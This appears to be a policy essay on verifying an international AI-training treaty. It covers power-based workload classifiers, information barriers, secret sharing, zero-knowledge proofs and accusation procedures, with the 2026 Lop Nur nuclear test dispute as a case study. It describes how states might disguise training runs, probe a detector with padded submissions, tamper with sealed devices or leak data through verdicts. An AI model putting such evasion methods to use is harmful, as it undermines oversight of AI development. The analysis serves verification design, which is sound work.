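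Their remedy is to use test data independent of both the model and its training data. For a treaty, the inspecting side would first commit to the whole classifier, including the threshold. It would then make new recordings of disguised training, and the inspected state would make new recordings of the permitted work it most expects to cause false alarms. The laboratory would never reuse these recordings in a later audit.

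Even totals can reveal how the detector treats a single recording. If the inspected state submits 99 recordings of an idle chip and one of a disguised training run, it learns from a total of zero alarms that the disguise works. The laboratory should therefore check what each side has submitted, reject such padding and pool the results of many different workloads.

Trials are good at measuring error rates but poor at finding backdoors. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen recordings, the two sides can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such recordings. But a deliberate trigger would almost never appear in that sample by chance. An exemption based on something ordinary is easier to find. For example, the laboratory could run the same disguised job on American and Chinese chips and see whether the classifier catches it much more often on one than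 on the other.

### A box that shows only the verdict

The inspected state also has to know that the detector doesn't leak the state's secrets. Researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the early 1990s, because a warhead's radiation can reveal how it is built. Their proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and displays only pass or fail.

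*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two versions. One checks agreed properties, such as whether an object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. The other compares the object with a template recorded from a real warhead. The choice between them resembles the choice between a fitted classifier and a recorded signature. Like a recorded signature, the template is sensitive, and the two sides have to store it somewhere.

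The host country has to be confident that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspectors have to be confident that the verdict comes from a real measurement (authentication). These aims conflict because each side wants to examine the device without the other interfering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification may involve intrusive access without an inspector present, giving the host a prime opportunity to tamper. The inspectors may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled the host's secrets.

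Random selection helps inspectors guard against tampering. In a 2010 exercise by Britain and Norway, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). In a hypothetical case, a host brings ten identical devices, and inspectors choose one at random to use and five others to take apart. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 50% chance that they dismantle it. Tampering with two lowers the host's chance of success to about 9%, because the inspectors must use one and leave the other intact.

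Taking a device apart helps only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and some changes are too small to see even under close inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

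Kütt and Glaser therefore built a barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them. Nobody designing the processor in the 1970s could have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection. The machine sorts radiation into 12 energy ranges, compares the result with a template and can detect subtle differences in two to three minutes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further by using analogue electronics, on the grounds that nobody can fully inspect modern digital chips.

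A workload classifier would need more computing power for some sensors than for others. The Apple's processor runs at about a million cycles a second, which leaves five cycles for each of Kimpson's nearly 200,000 current samples a second, far too few to compute his features. But the processor could probably handle nine chip readings once a second, if the forest were small enough to fit in its memory.

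Kütt and Glaser found in 2019 that almost 30 years of work on information barriers had produced no widely accepted system. According to a paper published by the United Nations (2010), Britain and Norway began building a simple and fairly cheap barrier together in 2007. American researchers had started much earlier. A warhead barrier mainly protects the host's secrets, and the two sides can negotiate the pass mark openly. A secret workload classifier is a harder case because the box in the data centre would have to hide the recording from the inspectors and the classifier from the host.

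A dishonest classifier could also use its verdicts to smuggle out information about the state's models. Each verdict is a single bit, but 100,000 chips with 17,280 windows each per day would produce up to 216 megabytes a day. Releasing only one verdict per chip per day would reduce this to 12.5 kilobytes.

Cankaya and colleagues show how a state can check what a monitoring device sends to inspectors. The device taps the data centre's outside connections and sends inspectors only hashes, short codes computed from the traffic. A passive optical splitter, which contains no processor, gives the state a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The state knows the original traffic, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that the transmission contains nothing else. The device also adjusts the timing of the hashes so that their delays can't carry a hidden message. Inspectors can later pick hashes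 at random and require the state to send the matching data to a secure facility.

With a secret classifier, the state could use the same splitter to count the bits leaving, but it couldn't check that they were genuine verdicts because it couldn't recompute them. A published classifier is therefore much easier to check for leaks.

### Who could hold the secret

| Custodian | Leak | Bias | Refusal | Cost |
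|---|---|---|---|---|
| International secretariat | Staff could pass the secret to their governments | Members may suspect staff of favouring some states | Its governing board or main funders could stop it | One expert team and secure premises |
| Each party runs a private detector on shared recordings | A leak exposes only that party's detector | Each side distrusts the other's alarms | Neither can stop the other's detector while it has the recordings | Two teams, and recordings that a rival can study |
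| Both parties jointly | Neither has the whole secret, if they also fitted it jointly | Each can check the other's contribution | Either can stop it | Slow joint computation |
| Sealed device in the data centre | The inspected state has months alone with it | Depends on who built it | The inspected state can unplug it or report a fault | Special hardware and regular replacement |

A secretariat is the most familiar choice for holding the detector's secret parts. States already let IAEA staff keep inspection plans confidential, though the staff of a new AI inspectorate would need time to earn similar trust. Private detectors work like the national screening that the nuclear test ban treaty allows.

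The sealed device is the most exposed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by governments as an open problem. If the inspected state opens the device without leaving a trace, it gets white-box knowledge of the classifier without the inspectors knowing. A device that erases itself when disturbed would protect the classifier, but the state could then disable the detector by knocking it and claim that was an accident.

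A guarded room may be better than a sealed box. Baker and colleagues discuss computers that analyse data inside a shielded room, possibly a large metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. People the inspected state trusts would check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but the state already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

### Splitting the secret between holders

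No custodian needs to hold the whole classifier. Secret sharing splits a number into pieces so that a chosen number of pieces recovers it and fewer reveal nothing. To split the number 5 between three holders, somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

5 + 3x (mod 17).

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders get the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine a line. The holders of 8 and 14 know the line rises by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3 and the value at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives that holder's value. A real scheme would use much larger numbers and split every parameter this way.

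If each holder has an independent 5% chance of leaking its piece in a year, the chance that at least two leak is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%,

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single holder of the whole secret. The next table adds an invented 10% chance that any given holder refuses to cooperate when inspectors need the classifier.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that refusals block the classifier |
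|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 3% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of three holders to cooperate makes both a leak and a blocked inspection less likely than relying on one holder. Requiring all three makes a leak very unlikely, but gives every holder a veto, which a cheater would use as soon as an inspection seemed likely to catch something.

The risk also depends on who holds the pieces. If the inspected state holds one of the three, it needs only one more, and the chance that at least one of the other two holders leaks is 9.75%. That is worse than giving the whole secret to one trustworthy custodian. If all three pieces are necessary, the state needs leaks from both of the others, which has a 0.25% chance, but it can then block every check by withholding its own piece. Under mutual inspection, the United States and China might therefore each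 want the pieces of the classifier used on its rival to be held outside that rival's control.

Leaked pieces also accumulate. Over five years, each holder has a 23% chance of leaking, and there is a 13% chance that at least two leak. The holders can prevent this accumulation by refreshing their pieces every year. They add a new random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, which changes the pieces to 12, 2 and 9 but leaves the secret at 5. A thief who combines the first holder's old piece, 8, with the second holder's new piece, 2, gets 14 instead of 5. With yearly refreshes, the five-year risk of exposing the secret is about 3.6%.

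### Computing with the pieces

If the holders combine their pieces to run the classifier, the computer running it has the whole secret, and one spy with access to that computer can steal it. The holders need to compute the verdict without combining their pieces, which cryptographers call secure multiparty computation.

Some steps are easy. To multiply the secret 5 by a public number such as 2, each holder doubles its own piece. The new pieces are 16, 5 and 11 after taking remainders, and any two of them recover 10. The holders don't have to exchange any messages until they reveal the answer. Comparing a hidden feature with a hidden cut-off is harder and takes several rounds of messages. A forest of 400 trees involves thousands of these comparisons. The holders would also have to work through every branch of each tree, since the path taken would reveal something about the recording. The full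 calculation would be too slow to monitor every chip constantly but might suit a small random sample.

The engineers who fitted a classifier have seen its parameters and may still have a copy after it is split, so a government that recruits one of them doesn't need any of the pieces. The holders could avoid this by also fitting the classifier through joint computation. Each side would contribute its own secret examples, and no side would learn the finished parameters. However, fitting takes far more computation than producing a verdict, and engineers would find it hard to correct mistakes in a classifier that none of them can see.

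### Committing now and publishing later

The classifier needn't stay secret forever. The inspecting side could commit to it at the start of the year and publish the file after retiring it. The inspected state would then check the file against the commitment and rerun the old recordings to see whether each verdict was right. An inspectorate that expects this check has much less reason to plant a biased rule.

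The commitment has to cover everything that affects a verdict, including the threshold and the way the program rounds numbers. Otherwise, both sides could honestly run the same file and get different answers. The treaty should allow only one commitment for each period, because a government that could submit ten might later reveal whichever one made its verdicts look best.

The inspecting side might refuse to publish a file that would embarrass it. To guard against this, it could encrypt the file and split the key among three custodians, who would release their parts on a fixed date. A custodian should first check that the encrypted file matches the commitment, since a key to the wrong file would be useless.

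Publishing old classifiers helps cheaters as well as auditors, because what a cheater learns from one version may still work against the next. A longer delay before publication reduces this risk, especially if later versions use new features, but a state that suffered false alarms would have to wait longer to find out why. It may also have to keep its recordings for years, because it can't rerun a verdict without them.

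### Proving a verdict without showing the classifier

A zero-knowledge proof could let the inspected state check a verdict immediately without seeing the classifier's parameters. The inspectors would prove that the classifier they committed to scores a particular recording above the committed threshold. The state would then know that they hadn't invented the alarm or switched classifiers.

Most work on proofs of this kind concerns much larger AI models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys several systems, and more measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *zkComposer* (2026) and *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

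| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One image, VGG-16 image classifier with 15 million weights | 2.2 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| One block of a language model | 41 seconds | *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* |
| 64 tokens from a language model | 148 seconds | *zkComposer* |
| One token, Llama-3 with 8 billion weights | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
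| One run of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| 2,048 tokens, a model with 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |

These times come from different machines and methods, so they can't be compared directly, but they do show how much time a proof adds to a computation. The 64-token proof took about 1,560 times as long as generating the response on the same 192-core machine. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one, and took 2.4 seconds in the Llama-2 example. But checking the proof for one block took about 0.2 seconds, roughly twice as long as running the block directly. If a classifier is public, rerunning it is simpler than using a proof.

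Proofs could in principle cover larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its proofs stay the same size however large the model is, though a short proof can still take a long time to produce. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that proofs for the most advanced models still need research and development, and found no product among the four vendors it examined.

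A workload classifier is tiny by comparison. Melissaris and colleagues' proof that a forest was fitted correctly includes running every example through every tree. The 5.5 minutes come to about 20 milliseconds per example when spread evenly over 16,384 examples. A proof of one verdict would have some fixed overhead, and a forest of 400 trees would take longer, but the proof seems more likely to take seconds than hours. The two sides could save more time by publishing the features, computing them openly from the recording, and proving only what happens inside the secret forest.

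Some faster methods reveal more. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected parts for checking. Each proof contains some of the model's weights, so many proofs could gradually expose a secret classifier. This might be acceptable if the inspecting side is about to replace the classifier.

A proof shows only that the committed classifier gave the stated answer for the recording. The classifier could still have a backdoor or a high false alarm rate, and the recording could be false if somebody has tampered with the meter. Third states are harder to convince than the inspected state, which already has the recording. If third states aren't allowed to see the recording, the proof must hide both it and the classifier, and the two sides would have to produce the proof jointly so that neither learns the other's secret.

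## Accusing a state on the evidence of a detector

An inspecting side that accuses a state of secret training must decide whether to explain how its detector works. An explanation would show cheaters what to avoid, but without one the accusation would persuade fewer governments.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments have long faced this choice with nuclear intelligence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back because doing so would expose their sources and methods. Publishing a satellite photograph of a hidden reactor, for instance, also shows the reactor's owner how much detail the satellite can capture.

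Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives it intelligence, and its staff analyse and act on that intelligence without circulating it widely. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other changes may explain part of the fall, such as the wider access inspectors gained under the additional protocol.

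The solution gives states that supply intelligence some leverage over the organisation, and its secrecy conflicts with the organisation's commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectorate, but critical to effective verification. The leverage would be a bigger problem under an AI treaty between the United States and China, because those two states would be both the inspectorate's main sources of intelligence and its main suspects.

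Publicity can do harm even when the accuser has no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. A workload classifier could have the same effect even if no state were cheating. If inspectors announced every alarm from a detector with a 3% false alarm rate, each government would keep hearing that its rival might be training in secret, and might decide that complying was naive.

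### A small signal near Lop Nur

In 2026 the United States publicly accused China of a nuclear test and then had to decide how much evidence to show. The State Department had raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's former test site, as early as 2019. Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse* cites two anonymous sources who thought the accusation probably drew on internal US reports from 2020. If they are right, the government kept its suspicion private for more than five years.

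On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban. He alleged that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less.

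The test ban organisation, CTBTO, replied that it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. On 11 February, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno had mentioned this just before making the accusation. Because so little evidence was public, China could attack the accuser's motives rather than address the evidence.

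On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw saw "very little" chance that it was anything but a single explosion. A news report reposted by Jewish World Review suggests that he meant to answer doubts about the first accusation.

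CTBTO said in a second statement that day that its stations had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These were far smaller, so CTBTO couldn't determine their cause from this data alone. The published coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, though location estimates from such weak signals may have large errors.

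The CTBTO's two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread as a denial that anything had happened. An AI inspectorate that reports "no alarm" should therefore also state the size of the smallest training run its detector could have caught.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the 9:18 signal independently. On 19 February it announced that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they often are in explosions. But WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, cautioned that the signal was weak and came from a single station. Earthquakes can also look like explosions, especially in data from one station, because nobody can tell how much the local rock has changed the waves.

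The dispute then moved into private talks. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). American officials used the talks to ask China to answer the accusation, according to Williams's summary of the Journal's report (*Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, 2026).

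On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. A week later, CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Such visits might build trust, but laboratory tours wouldn't show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

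### What outsiders could check

The Kazakh station is part of the test ban's monitoring network (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so other governments already had its recordings. NORSAR could publish its own analysis two days after Yeaw gave the time of the alleged test. If an AI treaty kept its recordings secret, outsiders would have only the accusation and the accused state's denial to go on.

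An accusation is much harder to check when it gives few details. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, started from the date in the news without knowing its time zone, and so searched three days of the network's data. The method compares new recordings with those of earlier events nearby, because waves from the same place have similar shapes even when noise nearly hides them. It can find signals about a tenth the size of the smallest that the standard method can find.

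The search found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. The only one of the 30 in the official bulletin was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov didn't match any of the others to the alleged test, but the method could miss a test in a place with no earlier recordings for comparison.

Other public evidence didn't settle the matter either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive. The size of the explosion can't be inferred from the size of the signal, because decoupling in hard rock can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. A signal that looks like 10 tonnes could come from an ordinary 10-tonne blast or a decoupled test of 200 to 400 tonnes.

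Open methods give clearer answers when the signal is stronger. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like the region's past earthquakes than its past nuclear tests. The 2022 event's waves were roughly a hundred times as large as those from the 2020 event.

Yeaw also said he had looked at "additional data" since the first analysis. If that data made him so confident, the United States kept the stronger part of its case secret. Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that the selected intelligence it did release showed Beijing what American monitoring can detect. That intelligence still didn't persuade independent experts.

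### What a workload alarm can show

An alarm from a power meter could leave inspectors in a similar position, even if the signal is strong. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tested three decision rules on simulated readings from a building's meter: a sum of several features, a logistic regression (a standard formula that turns features into a probability), and a random forest. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. The paper then applied them to five loads that don't train a model, with 200 five-minute recordings of each. The table's last column lists checks that could tell each load apart from training.

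| Load | Share scored as training | What could show that it isn't training |
|---|---|---|
| A full training cycle that discards each update | 100% | The weights never change |
| Computing gradients without updating the weights | 97–100% | The weights never change |
| A repetitive program unrelated to AI | 100% | The code |
| A power controller that switches regularly | 100% | A test of the hardware with no training running |
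| Inference requests that arrive in regular bursts | 100% | The log of requests |

A better classifier wouldn't fix this, because any program that uses only power readings must flag two loads equally often if their readings are the same. A faster meter wouldn't help with the first load either, because the computer does calculate the update before discarding it. The recordings are simulated, so real loads might be easier to distinguish, but this argument doesn't depend on the simulation.

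Some of these false alarms should become rarer in large data centres. The controllers on separate chips don't switch in step, so their combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from a synchronised training run grows in proportion to that number. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' signal is 100 times weaker relative to training than it is on a single chip. Large batches of ordinary inference could still produce a regular cycle.

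According to the study, a cheater has little reason to imitate training, since this would attract attention to what it is trying to hide. A state might still do so to discredit the detector. If it provoked a false accusation and then opened its machines to show that they had trained nothing, other governments might ignore the next alarm.

An alarm also doesn't show how much training took place. If the treaty allows small training runs, a permitted run could produce the same pattern. After an alarm, the inspecting side can honestly announce only that a group of machines ran on a schedule that looks like training.

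### Four steps from alarm to verdict

Inspectors can rule out false alarms before anyone makes an accusation. In an invented example, they check 10,000 groups of chips in a year, and 10 of the groups are secretly used for training. The detector flags 8 of those 10, plus 300 honest groups. A second measurement clears 200 of the honest groups and mistakenly clears one cheater. The operators' explanations then clear 90 more honest groups and one more cheater. Inspectors read the code at the remaining 16 and find training at 6. If every group had been accused at the first alarm, about 97% of the accusations would have been false.

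| Step | What the inspecting side reveals | What the inspected state reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Ideally nothing | Nothing new |
| Ask for an explanation | Which machines and what time | Job logs, perhaps a repeat of the job |
| Inspect the code | Its right to inspect | Code, logs and saved weights, to a few inspectors |
| An agreed body decides | All the evidence that the charge relies on | Its defence |

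**Repeating the measurement** can rule out a fluke or a faulty sensor. The datacentre power study shows how to add up evidence from successive five-minute windows. Each window gets a p-value, the chance that a window without training would score at least as high. A running total starts at 1, and each window multiplies it by

1/(2√p).

A window with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the running total by 5, while one with a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. When no training is taking place, the multiplier averages 1, so the total does not tend to grow. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which would take 25 minutes if five windows in a row had p-values of 0.01. Inspectors can stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above the planned 0.1%, provided the windows are independent. One disguise hid training in 55% of single windows, but this test caught 95% of those runs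 within three hours and all of them within six.

Repeating the measurement doesn't protect an innocent operator whose permitted program always looks like training. If every window has a p-value of 0.01, the total passes 240 million within an hour, and the accusation is still false. The second measurement should therefore use a different kind of sensor where possible, and the threshold should come from the data centre's own recordings of permitted work.

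The operator can also learn from a second visit that the first one raised an alarm. Suppose inspectors check 100 of 10,000 machines at random each day and return the next day to three that they flagged. The next day's random checks would also include about one of the machines they had not flagged, so a machine that gets a second visit has a 75% chance of having been flagged. If inspectors also revisit 10 machines that raised no alarm, the chance falls to 21%. They can instead recheck stored recordings, which reveals nothing to the operator.

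**Asking for an explanation** requires more disclosure. An honest operator needs to know which machines ran the suspicious work and when, just as seismologists needed the time of the event at Lop Nur. It doesn't need the threshold or the classifier's score. The operator can offer its job log and rerun the job while inspectors measure it. If the pattern returns, the job probably explains it, unless the operator declared that job as cover for training.

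The request also gives a cheater time to delete the evidence, so inspectors should secure the logs and storage before they ask. Sealed logs, like the IAEA's mailbox declarations, would help too.

**Inspecting the code** is the first step that can show training directly, and it doesn't depend on the detector that raised the alarm. Inspectors can check whether the program changes a model's weights and saves them, and estimate how much computation it used. They also have to confirm that this program was the one running during the alarm, for example by running it on similar chips and comparing the results with the sealed records.

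The Lop Nur dispute never reached a comparable stage. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides ways to deal with disputed claims, including on-site inspections, but members can use them only once it is in force, which still requires nine more ratifications. An AI treaty would need its inspection powers in effect before the first alarm, because a state under suspicion has little reason to agree to new ones.

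Inspectors can report what they found on the machines, but governments decide whether it broke the treaty and what to do about it. Governments also vote on inspections, and the rules differ between treaties. Under the test ban's text, an on-site inspection needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The second rule suits computers better because evidence on them can disappear within hours. A treaty with only two members can't settle a dispute by majority vote, so it would need neutral experts whose report both sides had agreed in advance to accept or at least to publish.

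### Starting with a secret and finishing with public evidence

Inspectors can use a secret detector to choose where to look, much as the US tax service uses a secret formula to choose whom to audit. The case against the state can then rest on what the inspectors find. The code, the logs and the treaty's definition of training can be open to both the accused state and the deciding body. A false alarm from a biased classifier then leads to a wasted inspection instead of a false conviction.

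This works only if inspectors don't have to justify each inspection. If they had to prove their suspicion first, they would reveal the secret at the third step instead of the fourth. A treaty could give each side a fixed number of code inspections a year with no reasons required. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. In the example above, inspectors need 16. If they add another 16 at randomly chosen sites, an operator can't tell whether a visit followed an alarm or was random. The quota also limits how often a government can use alarms as an excuse to study its rival's models.

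Inspectors will sometimes find nothing even though the detector's owner is sure the alarm was correct. The owner can then drop the accusation or disclose the detector. Disclosure does less damage if the detector is already due for replacement. A cryptographic proof could show that the secret detector raised the alarm, but not that the alarm was correct. If the owner maintains the accusation without disclosing anything, other governments will be no better able to judge it than NORSAR was.

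A cheater may also have destroyed the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The treaty should therefore require operators to keep sealed logs, and it should make a missing log a violation in itself. Inspectors could then prove, under a published rule, that the state failed to account for its machines, even if they could not prove that it trained a model.
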